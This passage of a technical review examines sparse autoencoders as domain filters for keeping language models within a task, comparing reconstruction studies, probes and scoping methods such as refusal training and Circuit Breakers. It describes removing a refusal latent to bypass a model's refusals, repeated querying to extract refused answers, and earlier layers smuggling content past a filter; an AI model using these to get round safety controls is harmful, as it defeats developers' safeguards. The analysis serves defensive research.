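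The latents differ more. Those trained on the errors are typically active much less often on ordinary web text than those of the other two SAEs. In blind ratings, they were also more specific to mathematics or biology than latents trained from scratch. Fine-tuning barely changed the general SAE's encoder, and the latents were active on web text about as often as before. With this little data, a fine-tuned SAE may therefore be almost as general as the original.

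Koriagin and colleagues develop the error-based option on a larger scale. They call the second SAE a residual SAE and train it to predict e = x − x̂, the general SAE's reconstruction error, from the original activation x. Its prediction ê is added to the general SAE's output:

final reconstruction = x̂ + ê.

The residual SAE has 1,024 latents, of which about five are active per token. It has no decoder bias, so it adds nothing when none of its latents is active. On chemistry text, it raised the variance explained in Qwen from 57.1% to 71.6% and reduced the model's cross-entropy (its next-token loss) from 0.935 to 0.767. On Russian text, which the general SAE handled very badly, variance explained rose from 45.5% to 72.5% and cross-entropy fell from 4.716 to 2.060. The gains on United Nations debates were smaller, with variance explained rising from 69.3% to 77.4% and cross-entropy falling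 from 2.464 to 2.279.

Koriagin and colleagues compared the residual SAE with three other ways to adapt a general SAE. An extended SAE adds 1,024 latents to the general SAE and trains only those. Stitching fine-tunes a copy of the general SAE and moves the 1,024 latents that changed most back into the original. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Their results for chemistry were as follows:

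| Method | Variance explained, general text | Active latents, general text | Variance explained, chemistry | Active latents, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General SAE, unchanged | 71.9% | 50 | 57.1% | 47 |
| With residual SAE | 71.9% | 50 | 71.6% | 52 |
| Extended SAE | 71.4% | 52 | 72.6% | 56 |
| Stitching | 71.5% | 50 | 59.0% | 49 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.8% | 95 | 83.7% | 50 |

Koriagin and colleagues favour the residual SAE because it improves results on chemistry text without harming those on general text. They describe the result of full fine-tuning as catastrophic forgetting. For a filter, however, full fine-tuning should be preferred. An SAE that keeps all the general features will pass general text as well as it did before, and adding a residual SAE can't restrict the model further. Methods that keep the general SAE are therefore good for interpreting a domain but poorly suited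 to restricting a model to it.

Full fine-tuning comes closest to what a filter needs, since it reconstructs chemistry best and general text by far the worst. It still lets through 44.8% of the variance in general text, which is a lot. Part of this is probably legitimate, because the general text came from educational web pages, which share grammar and some science with the chemistry text. Another part may come from the fixed threshold, which allowed 95 latents to be active on general text but only 50 on chemistry. A strict limit of 50 would probably have lowered that figure.

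Fine-tuning a general autoencoder may also leave general features in place. The reconstruction loss doesn't update a latent that is inactive on every chemistry token, so the latent can stay almost unchanged unless a term for reviving dead latents repurposes it. Features for Python could survive this way without affecting the chemistry results. Training from scratch avoids the problem, and deleting latents that are inactive on domain text should reduce it.

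Short training can also lower the variance explained on general text, though not in a useful way. Koriagin and colleagues found reductions of up to 31% with residual SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, which they attribute to poorly defined features. The reduction nearly disappeared beyond about 200 million tokens. A developer who tested an undertrained SAE might mistake this drop for restriction to the domain. Error-trained latents are rarely active on ordinary web text, so they might still be good inputs for a scope detector.

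### What goes wrong when the dictionary is too narrow

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes features that tend to occur together, rather than learning only the most common ones, because a mixture reduces the average squared error. This is a drawback of using a small dictionary as a filter, though one may still be attractive because it has fewer directions that can represent an unwanted input.

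A calculation with probabilities from one of their examples illustrates the effect. Suppose feature A is present on 40% of tokens, while feature B is present on 10% and only ever appears together with A. In biology, A might be "enzyme" and B "enzyme that cuts DNA". Both features have size 1 and their directions are perpendicular. An SAE with one latent, the same direction in encoder and decoder, and no biases could represent A perfectly and ignore B, which would give an average squared error of 0.1. If its direction is 0.96A + 0.29B instead, the error falls to about 0.07, so training moves the latent toward the mixture. When two features tend not to appear together, the latent for one also mixes in a negative amount of the other.

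The mixture does little harm on text like the training text, but it could distort activations from other text. Suppose another domain contains B without A. The latent then takes the value 0.29, and the filter outputs about 0.28A + 0.08B. It has removed most of B and added A, which the text didn't contain. Hedging could therefore cause some of the rewriting described in the previous section.

Features without a latent can also enter the decoder bias. In a toy model with two independent features and one latent, Chanin and colleagues found that the latent learned one feature correctly, while the bias learned the other at a strength of 0.2, the probability that this feature was present. A domain filter with such a bias would add 0.2 of that feature to every output, including outputs for tax law.

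To detect hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both the extended SAE and an unextended copy. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should lose the parts that the new latents represent. They measured how much the old directions changed along the new ones and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Every SAE showed some hedging, and it was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below. L0 had a smaller effect, and the choice of layer mattered little.

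In one case, a single added latent came to respond to CSS style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most in the expected direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link style sheets. This older latent had apparently been representing part of the new latent's feature.

A biology SAE might suffer less from hedging than a general SAE of the same width, because biology text presumably contains fewer features. Chanin and colleagues studied only SAEs trained on general text, so this is a guess. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but also gives the SAE more directions for reconstructing text from outside biology. The developer therefore has to compare several widths on text from inside and outside the domain.

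### How many latents should be active

A low L0 restricts a filter's output, as the previous section explained, but an L0 below the number of features present also makes latents mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrate this with artificial data whose true features they know. Their smallest example has five features, two of which are present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learns all five correctly. They then set L0 to 1.8 and start training from the correct solution. The SAE moves away from it, and four of the latents take on part of the fifth feature, which tends to occur with theirs.

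When L0 is too low, mixing features can lower reconstruction error, so the error won't reveal the problem. In a larger example with 50 features, about 11 are present at once. With L0 set to 5, an SAE that contained the true features had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE with mixed features reached 2.73. Choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error at a given L0, which is common practice, would therefore select the one with the wrong features. An L0 that is too high also mixes features, but many latents remain correct, whereas an L0 that is too low affects every latent.

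Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a score that helps to find a suitable L0 without knowing the true features. Most features are absent from any given token, so a latent that represents a single feature should point in a direction nearly perpendicular to most activations. A latent that mixes many features will overlap with a lot of them. The score is calculated as follows:

1. Subtract the decoder bias from each activation in a batch of b tokens.
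2. Take the dot product of each result with every decoder direction.
3. Sort all the dot products from largest to smallest.
4. Read off the value at position n × b, where n is well above any plausible L0 and at most about half the number of latents.

A low score suggests little mixing. In the artificial data with 50 features, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the score rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200. Small sets of latents were also best at identifying concepts in text when L0 was near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low. They also consider the score an imperfect guide, since it sometimes stays low when L0 is too high.

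This advice may not apply to a filter, because nobody needs to interpret its latents. When L0 is too low, the SAE learns combinations of features that are common in biology text. These combinations fit biology well and might fit other subjects badly, so the mixing that spoils interpretation could make the filter more selective. But it could also cause the filter to replace more of an unwanted request with biology content instead of erasing it. No experiment described here compares the two effects, so a developer would do best to train SAEs at several values of L0, perhaps from 20 to 200, and measure the loss on biology text and on other text.

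### Choosing which information survives

Two SAEs with the same L0 and reconstruction error can preserve different information, and squared error doesn't measure whether they preserve what the task needs. Deshpande proposes changing the training loss so that the SAE also preserves information that simple predictors can extract from the activations.

Suppose a table X holds one activation per row, and a list y gives a number for each row, such as 1 if the token comes from a passage about plants and 0 if not. Ridge regression finds a linear formula that predicts y from X, with a penalty λ on large weights. For n rows, its predictions are K_X y, where

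K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Fitting a new formula to the reconstructions X̂ gives the predictions K_X̂ y. The loss of information about y is the squared difference between these predictions and those from the original activations, ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖². Deshpande adds this quantity, averaged over many choices of y, to the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms. The "decoder" in "decoder-preserving" refers to these predictors, not the SAE's own decoder. The reconstruction term is still necessary because rotating all the activations together would leave the predictions unchanged but make the activations unusable by the later layers.

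If y is random, the new term protects all predictable information about equally. A developer can instead give more weight to chosen tasks. In a simplified case where the SAE can keep only some of the perpendicular directions in X, Deshpande shows that it should keep those with the highest scores

ω · (σ² / (σ² + nλ))²,

where σ² measures the strength of the direction in the data and ω is its importance to the tasks. Suppose σ²/nλ is 9 for one direction and 1 for another. With equal importance, the scores are 0.81 and 0.25, and the stronger direction survives. If the weaker direction is more than 3.24 times as important, it survives instead.

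Protecting chosen tasks could help a filter preserve weak signals that biology answers depend on, if it works on real domain tasks. So far, the evidence for it comes only from artificial data, on which Deshpande reduced the median distortion of the protected tasks by about a quarter, from 0.1755 to 0.1332, with no apparent loss in reconstruction quality. On GPT-2 small, Deshpande tested only the version that treats all tasks alike. It reduced distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% in three training runs and matched ordinary SAEs on reconstruction.

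Deshpande's guarantee applies only to predictors that are refitted after reconstruction, so it doesn't cover the later layers of a language model, which keep their old weights. When Deshpande inserted the SAEs in GPT-2, predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original model's than with ordinary SAEs. But on a test where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, accuracy was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points lower. A developer who checked only average KL divergence would have missed this drop, so a biology filter also needs testing on biology questions. The language model results cover a single layer, and Deshpande leaves other layers and models to future work.

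Protecting biology tasks also doesn't specify what the SAE should lose. With a fixed number of active latents, something else presumably gets worse, but that could as easily be the grammar the tutor needs as an unwanted skill. Training could in principle penalise the SAE for preserving particular unwanted tasks, but this would again require a list of prohibitions.

### Adapting the model to its filter

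A developer can also leave the SAE alone and change the language model around it. Chen and colleagues do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new output = Wx + ABx.

Training changes only A and B, which contain far fewer parameters than W does. Chen and colleagues insert a frozen general SAE and train A and B to minimise the KL divergence between the predictions of the model with the SAE and those of the original model.

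In tests on Gemma models with 15 million tokens of general text, this removed 30% to 55% of the increase in loss caused by the SAE. In the hypothetical biology example from the first section, where the SAE raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.5, the same improvement would lower it to between roughly 2.2 and 2.35. Adapting only the layer just after the SAE achieved 88% of the reduction from adapting all the later layers. The loss got worse on 37% of tokens, even though it fell on average.

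Adaptation helped less on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Gemma-2-9B scored 70.0% originally, 64.2% with the SAE, and 65.7% with the SAE and adaptation. Across the three model sizes, adaptation recovered about a quarter to a third of the lost points.

Adapting the later layers on general text would work against a domain filter, because the objective trains them to imitate the original model on code and tax law too, using whatever traces the filter lets through. Training on biology alone avoids this and might recover some of the lost biology performance with little downside. It could still weaken the filter somewhat, because layers that get better at using damaged grammar or arithmetic features may also use them for other subjects. The developer should therefore measure out-of-domain loss again after adaptation.

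Only the layers after the filter should change. Chen and colleagues sometimes adapt earlier layers too, which is reasonable when the aim is to preserve the original model's behaviour. In a filtered model, however, the earlier layers could learn to encode information in directions that the SAE preserves. This could carry forbidden content past the filter, even if the training text contained only biology.

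Adaptation doesn't make the model dependent on its SAE filter. When Chen and colleagues removed the SAE, the adapted models scored about as well on MMLU as the originals. Gemma-2-2B scored 50.0%, compared with 49.3% before adaptation, and Gemma-2-9B scored 68.8%, compared with 70.0%. Anyone able to remove the filter would probably regain most of the general model. Adapting on biology alone might give a different result, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it.

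### Using an SAE to choose training data

*FineScope* instead uses SAEs to prepare a specialised model and leaves them out of the finished model. It trains general SAEs on a broad collection of web pages, code, books and papers, because they are used to compare examples from many subjects. To save computation, each SAE covers only the numbers in an activation that respond most strongly to small changes in the input.

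The user supplies about ten examples of the desired domain. Each SAE converts these examples and every candidate in a large mixed collection into vectors. A candidate's score is its highest cosine similarity to any of the user's examples, and the 100 highest-scoring candidates from each SAE go into the domain dataset. For the sciences, the selections from all the SAEs produced 2,100 examples.

A pruning program then estimates how much each block of weights contributes to performance on the selected data and removes the blocks that contribute least. Fine-tuning the pruned model on answers from the original model or another strong model recovers some of the lost performance. *FineScope* reports better results than its baseline fine-tuning methods with up to 35% of the parameters removed, and an average gain of 11.5 points on mathematical reasoning across the pruned models.

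Pruning deletes weights permanently, so there is no inserted part to remove. But its purpose is to make the model smaller while keeping it good at the domain, and a block needed for biology may also support legal writing or code. The finished model has no SAE to limit its activations, so whatever abilities remain in its weights are available to every request. The developer of a filter could still use the selection step to build a clean training set for the domain SAE from a handful of biology examples.

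## Measurements of reconstruction inside and outside the training data

Several groups have measured how well SAEs reconstruct activations from text like their training data, from unfamiliar text, or from both. Most were studying interpretability and treat poor reconstruction of unfamiliar text as a defect, whereas an SAE used as a filter is meant to reconstruct such text poorly. None of the groups tried to restrict a model, so their results are evidence about whether SAEs reconstruct unfamiliar text poorly, but not about whether this would keep a model within a task domain.

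### Gains inside the domain

The medical study *Resurrecting the Salmon* has the most detailed results on in-domain reconstruction. It trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and their answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. It compared these with SAEs of the same width from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of general SAEs. On medical text, the domain SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance at every L0 tested. They also had consistently higher loss recovered, although the paper shows this only in graphs.

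The researchers then fitted a linear map to predict the remaining error vector from the original activation, as Engels, Smith and Tegmark had done. The map predicted less of the error for the domain SAEs than for the Gemma Scope SAEs. The researchers concluded that the domain SAEs had learned most of the linear structure in medical activations and left a smaller, mostly nonlinear error.

Another measurement complicates this conclusion. When they added the linear prediction to the reconstruction, the domain SAEs left more of the variance unexplained than the general ones did. By the paper's definition, a general SAE with a linear correction may therefore come closer to the original medical activation than a domain SAE with one. The result still suits a filter. A linear correction would recover little of the accuracy lost in the domain, so a developer has less reason to add one and risk restoring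 out-of-domain content.

The gain may be overstated. Training used 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens, and the paper describes no separate test set, so the domain SAEs may have had an advantage on questions they had already processed. The questions also share a uniform format, with answer options and often an explanation, so part of the gain could come from learning that format rather than medicine.

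*Resurrecting the Salmon* does not test its medical SAE on non-medical text, so it leaves open whether the SAE reconstructs such text poorly. The paper's example latents suggest that the SAE would reconstruct some of it. Alongside latents for infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, the SAE learned one for negation and one for conjunctions and prepositions that mark exceptions, both of which are common in tax law.

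### Two SAEs tested on each other's text

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on text similar to their training data and on text unlike it. They trained two SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model. One was trained on text from the Pile and the other on text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. Everything else was the same, including the 32,768 latents, the 400 million training tokens, the ReLU design and the chat formatting around each text. The rise in loss below is L_SAE − L_orig, in nats.

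| Training text | Test text | L0 | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% | 0.280 |

Each SAE does better on the kind of text it was trained on, as a filter requires. But the chat SAE would make a weak filter. Its variance explained is only 7 percentage points lower on the Pile than on chat, and its loss recovered is only 2.5 points lower. The SAEs differ more clearly in how much they raise the loss. On Pile text, the chat SAE raises it more than twice as much as the Pile SAE does. With the chat SAE in place, the model gives the correct next token about 54% of its original probability, on a geometric average, compared with 76% for the Pile SAE. The model therefore writes worse with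 the chat SAE, but it keeps most of its ability to handle web text.

Both SAEs also use more latents on unfamiliar text, so a fixed limit, as in TopK, would probably have widened the gap.

The gap might also be wider for a narrower domain. People ask chatbots about nearly everything, so the two datasets differ more in form than in subject. The chemistry SAE that Koriagin and colleagues made by full fine-tuning had a gap of 39 points between chemistry and general text, though the model and the kind of SAE were different. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE per dataset for the main comparison and calculated each figure from 20 passages of 2,048 tokens, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

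### One direction that the averages conceal

Kissane and colleagues focused mainly on a single direction, which earlier research had linked to refusal. To find it, they recorded the last-token activation for each instruction in 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then subtracted the average harmless-instruction activation from the average harmful-instruction activation. They then recalculated the direction from each SAE's reconstructions of the same activations.

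The direction from the chat SAE was considerably closer to the original than the one from the Pile SAE, in both angle and squared error. Kissane and colleagues also approximated the original direction with a weighted sum of latents, and a single latent from the chat SAE gave a better approximation than 32 latents from the Pile SAE.

To check that the latents affected behaviour, they removed the direction of each SAE's most refusal-like latent from the model at every layer and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat SAE's latent bypassed the model's refusals more often than removing the Pile SAE's latent did, and slightly more often than removing the refusal direction. They suspect that the Pile contains a fair amount of harmful text but very few harmful instructions. The Pile SAE's latent often activated on words such as "bomb", while the chat SAE's latent mostly activated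 at the end of a harmful request.

The SAE's training text mattered more here than the version of the model. An SAE trained on chat text using the base model (the version before chat training) reconstructed the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the Pile using the chat model. This supports the premise of using an SAE as a filter, because it shows that a developer can influence which information the SAE preserves by choosing its training text.

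Average reconstruction scores are a poor guide to any one ability. On chat text, the two SAEs differ by less than 6 points in variance explained and by about 1 point in loss recovered, yet they differ greatly in how well they preserve a direction that controls whether the model refuses. Conversely, a biology filter might reconstruct Python activations poorly on average but still preserve the few directions needed for a simple program. High error on out-of-domain text shows that the SAE has lost or distorted information, but not which abilities the model has lost.

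Variance explained can hide even a large loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance in the activations. Nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction, which the SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. Of the variance in all the other directions, which the paper calls content variance, they leave 33% unexplained. If w₁ is the share of the total variance along the dominant direction, then approximately

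unexplained share of content variance / unexplained share of total variance = 1 / (1 − w₁).

For this model, the ratio is about 890. If a filter left 33% of the content variance unexplained on biology and 80% on Python, and the ratio were the same for both, the usual score would be 99.96% for biology and 99.91% for Python. A developer could easily conclude from these scores that the filter restricted nothing. Calculating the score without the dominant direction would make the difference visible.

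A low reconstruction score outside the domain also means little without the score inside it, because an SAE that reconstructs everything poorly can exclude unfamiliar inputs too. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) similarly notes that when SAE latents are used to detect concepts, detectors that rarely respond to unfamiliar inputs may also perform much worse on familiar data. It adds that artificial inputs and real examples of an unseen category test different things, so a developer should test a biology filter on real legal text and code, not just on random vectors.

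### How different the text has to be

Small changes in the input have little effect on a general SAE. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on documents cut to 1,024 tokens, then tested them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each. Over the last 1,024 tokens of each document, the average reconstruction error was only 12% higher than on the training data and had levelled off, while L0 rose from 50 to 55.

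He and colleagues also tested the SAEs from the base model on its instruction-tuned version, using 4,000 real chat histories. They found no significant deterioration except in the SAEs at the last layer. One SAE at layer 15 raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model and by 0.090 on the instruction-tuned model. They warn that the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the SAE fits the chat model better, since predictions on chat text may be less sensitive to errors in the activations. This is another reason to be careful when comparing a filter's effect on loss across domains. A small rise in loss on code could mean that the filter let code features through, or that much of the code was easy to predict without them.

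*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) also reports high loss recovered for SAEs on Wikipedia text, which it treats as out of distribution, but 64% of the SAEs' training text came from the Pile. In these studies, "out of distribution" often means a different dataset rather than a different subject, so good results on such data do not show that a biology SAE would reconstruct activations on tax law text well.

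A change of format can matter even when the subject stays the same. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma 2B on physics, using a 9,200-token sample of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related web text. They inserted the SAE in the model and measured the model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on physics papers and on physics instruction data. They included the instruction data to see whether the SAE had learned physics or only the style of a paper.

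Fine-tuning on the retrieved text gave lower perplexity on physics papers, at the same L0, than fine-tuning on the whole web collection. SAEs trained on text found by keyword matching did reasonably well on papers but much worse on the instruction data, while those trained on text found by similarity of meaning did better on both. Repeated passes over the original sample improved results on papers but worsened them on the instruction data, probably because the SAE had overfitted to the structure of the papers.

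A biology filter that overfitted to textbooks in this way might damage a student's question but let through tax law written like a textbook. Tests on held-out textbook pages would miss both problems, so a developer should also test on out-of-domain text formatted like the domain text.

### Testing for particular information with probes

A probe can show whether a particular piece of information survives reconstruction. The simplest probe is a linear classifier trained on activations, for example to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If a probe trained on the reconstructions does worse than one trained on the original activations, the SAE has removed some of the information or made it harder to read.

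Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a comparison in 2025, using layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They wanted to detect harmful intent even when the user disguised it with a jailbreak. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains. They trained the probe on 4,046 examples and tested it out of distribution on 3,850 examples drawn from different datasets and jailbreaks.

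Their measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Probes on the original activations scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 out of distribution. The table gives the loss in performance, presumably also in AUROC, when the probe used reconstructions instead.

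| SAE | Training data | Test data | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstructions kept nearly all the information the probe needed for the kinds of request in the training data, but not for new kinds. This may be because the SAE discards part of the signal that all harmful requests share, so the probe relies on patterns that hold only in the training data.

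Smith and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only a few latents. No single latent was enough to fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar requests, but they were distinctly worse than ordinary probes out of distribution. The researchers had expected sparse probes to do better on new jailbreaks, since a probe with fewer inputs has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

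Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of this gap for sparse probes. It helped much less with probes on the full reconstruction, where the loss fell only from 0.048 to 0.039. Training SAEs on chat data from scratch gave similar results to fine-tuning. Adding the probe's own harmful and harmless prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference, though the results were noisy. Smith and colleagues cited these findings and other groups' negative results as reasons to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

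For a filter, the out-of-distribution result is much less discouraging, but it isn't evidence that an SAE restricts activations to a domain. A drop of 0.048 still leaves an AUROC of about 0.95, so the reconstructions preserved most of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. A biology filter that preserved the content of programming requests equally well would probably restrict very little. The new jailbreaks were outside the probe's training data, but not necessarily outside the SAE's. The experiment therefore doesn't compare an SAE's performance inside and outside its own domain, and it didn't include an SAE trained on a narrow subject.

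Smith and colleagues also trained a new probe for each set of reconstructions, whereas the later layers of a filtered model keep their old weights. However, those layers can combine information nonlinearly, which a linear probe cannot do. Probe results are therefore useful for detecting leaks, but only a test of the whole model can show whether it still writes working code.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found the same weakness in SAE probes on a wider range of tasks. It used eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language or by having cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Probes on the original activations usually generalized better than probes on SAE latents.

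### Training an SAE to cope with unfamiliar text

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues tried to reduce this weakness by changing the training data. They attribute it partly to shortcuts that an SAE learns when features often occur together. For example, a latent for words starting with S may come to respond only to short ones, because more specific latents cover the rest. This is efficient on the training text, but the general latent then fails in unfamiliar cases.

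Their remedy is to replace each token with "..." with 30% probability before the language model processes the text, then train the SAE on the resulting activations as usual. The missing words change the context of the surrounding words, so features that normally occur together do so less reliably, and the shortcuts become less useful.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs of 4,096 latents and an L0 of 20. On the eight datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, masking improved the average out-of-distribution score of SAE probes by 1.48% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma. Probes on the original activations still did better. Masking lowered the variance explained on ordinary text from 72.2% to 71.3% for Pythia and from 53.5% to 53.1% for Gemma. With an L0 of 160, masking raised the variance explained by about one percentage point in both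 models.

Masking is meant to do the opposite of filtering, at least for text from other subjects. If it makes a biology SAE learn more general features, it may also help the SAE reconstruct code and tax law. Narayanaswamy and colleagues did not measure reconstruction on other subjects, so the size of this effect is unknown. Masking could still be useful within biology, because students write incomplete sentences and mention familiar concepts in combinations that no textbook contains.

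## Experiments on what a restricted model can still do

To find out which tasks a restricted model can still do, a researcher has to insert the SAE, give the model tasks from inside and outside the domain, and score its answers. Reconstruction scores don't measure this.

Hernandez's MIT thesis is the most direct test of domain filters. Its abstract ranks them above LoRA fine-tuning and prompting for safety, with room for improvement, but gives no figures. A filter could make a model safer without confining it to a domain. Inserting a general SAE can also make jailbreaks fail more often, so some of the safety gain might come from replacing activations, regardless of what text the SAE was trained on. A filter could even improve safety by making every answer useless.

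In the broadest comparison of scoping methods, by Yunis and colleagues, prompting and ordinary LoRA fine-tuning are the two weakest methods at rejecting unfamiliar requests. A filter that beats these two baselines may still be worse than other methods developers already have.

### Refusing a task and being unable to do it

A model restricted to biology tutoring might fail to write a Python program because it recognises the request and declines, or because it tries and the program doesn't run. Most scoping methods are designed to make the model decline, while a domain filter is designed to make its attempts fail. These two outcomes need different measurements.

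A user can keep asking a model that refuses, and Rauba and colleagues show the risk with a short calculation. If a model gives the unwanted answer with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 1% of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63%. If the model can't work out the answer, asking it again helps only as much as guessing again would.

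A rejection rate measures refusals. To measure inability, a researcher needs answers to score, and has to allow for lucky guesses. One simple measure is

retained ability = (accuracy after restriction − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knows no law should still score about 25% on the law questions by chance. If a model's accuracy on them falls from 65% to 45%, it has kept half of its ability above chance. A score near zero is a sign that the model refused to answer and the researchers counted its refusals as wrong answers, and it doesn't show that the model has forgotten anything.

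### How reliably models refuse

Yunis and colleagues took their tasks mainly from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks, and grouped them into categories such as sentiment analysis, summarisation, story writing and program execution (working out the result of a described function). They usually trained with 2,048 prompts from allowed tasks and 2,048 from tasks to reject, and tested on 256 new prompts per category. They compared five basic methods:

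- Prompting tells the model to answer only the named kinds of task and otherwise to reply "I cannot answer that." All the other methods keep this prompt.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers for allowed tasks and on the refusal sentence for the rest.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the correct answer to the refusal on allowed tasks, and the refusal to the correct answer on the rest.
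- A probe leaves the model alone. It averages the request's activations at each layer, passes the averages to a small neural network, and lets the model answer only if that network accepts the request.
- Circuit Breakers, a method first developed for dangerous requests, changes the model's activations on rejected tasks until its output breaks down.

The table shows how often Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, rejected requests in two settings. The first allowed six kinds of classification and writing tasks, and the second allowed mathematical word problems and program execution. Each setting used the other's allowed tasks as examples to reject, and the unfamiliar tasks belonged to neither group of tasks.

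| Method | Writing: allowed tasks rejected | Writing: unfamiliar tasks rejected | Maths: allowed tasks rejected | Maths: unfamiliar tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

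Every method except prompting rejected at least 95% of requests from the tasks it had learned to reject. The methods differed more on unfamiliar tasks, which matter most for scoping because a developer can't list everything a user might ask. In the writing setting, supervised fine-tuning did worse on these tasks than the prompt alone, even though the fine-tuned model was also given the prompt. The model had apparently learned to reject mathematics and programming rather than everything outside its allowed tasks.

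The probe was the most consistent on unfamiliar tasks, but it rejected almost a fifth of allowed requests in the writing setting. Circuit Breakers rejected as many allowed requests as prompting did, probably because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour on allowed tasks, including its mistakes.

These percentages are approximate. Only two of the study's ten categories were unfamiliar in these settings, question answering and Alpaca (a set of general requests such as writing a recipe). Some Alpaca requests may belong to the allowed writing tasks, so rejecting them would be an error.

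Quality on allowed tasks also varied. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompted model scored 0.25 in the writing setting and 0.15 in the mathematics setting. Circuit Breakers left these scores almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning raised them to 0.46 and 0.26 because it also taught the model to do the tasks. The scores combine accuracy with a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, which Yunis and colleagues treat as a rough guide. A filter can't be expected to improve the model in this way, so it is fairer to compare its quality on allowed tasks with that of the unfiltered model.

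Delcourt and colleagues tried similar methods on smaller models, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They allowed the STEM subjects in MMLU (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and treated the other subjects as out-of-domain. These are the accuracies for the 3B model:

| Method | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 50.7% | 67.0% | 59.4% | 65.9% |
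| Fine-tuning | 50.3% | 65.8% | 57.3% | 65.0% |
| Prompt to reject other subjects | 47.6% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| The model itself as classifier | 48.6% | 54.5% | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| Probe | 43.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 4.3% |

The prompt barely restricted the model, and fine-tuning restricted it even less. By the retained-ability measure above, the fine-tuned 3B model kept 97% of its ability in the humanities. Fine-tuning had more effect on the 1B model, which kept about 91% of its STEM ability and 71% to 77% of its ability in the other three groups.

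The probe, a logistic regression on the model's activations, distinguished STEM questions from others with over 90% accuracy at the best layers. Its scores outside STEM are far below the 25% expected from guessing because Delcourt and colleagues count a rejected question as a wrong answer, so these scores measure refusal. Any question the probe let through would reach an unmodified model, which could answer it as well as before.

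Rejecting too much was a bigger problem for the smaller model. With the probe, the 3B model gave 86% as many correct STEM answers as before, but the 1B model gave only 53% as many. Yunis and colleagues also found that probes did badly on small models. They suggest that smaller activations compress the information more, which makes it harder for a small probe to separate.

Small differences between methods in the Delcourt results deserve little weight. The post reports STEM baselines of 33% and 48% in its text but 38.2% and 50.7% in its tables. Using the 3B model as its own classifier also appears to raise its accuracy in the social sciences from 59.4% to 65.3%. A classifier that only rejects questions can't produce extra correct answers, so something else must have changed, perhaps the sample of questions or the prompt wording.

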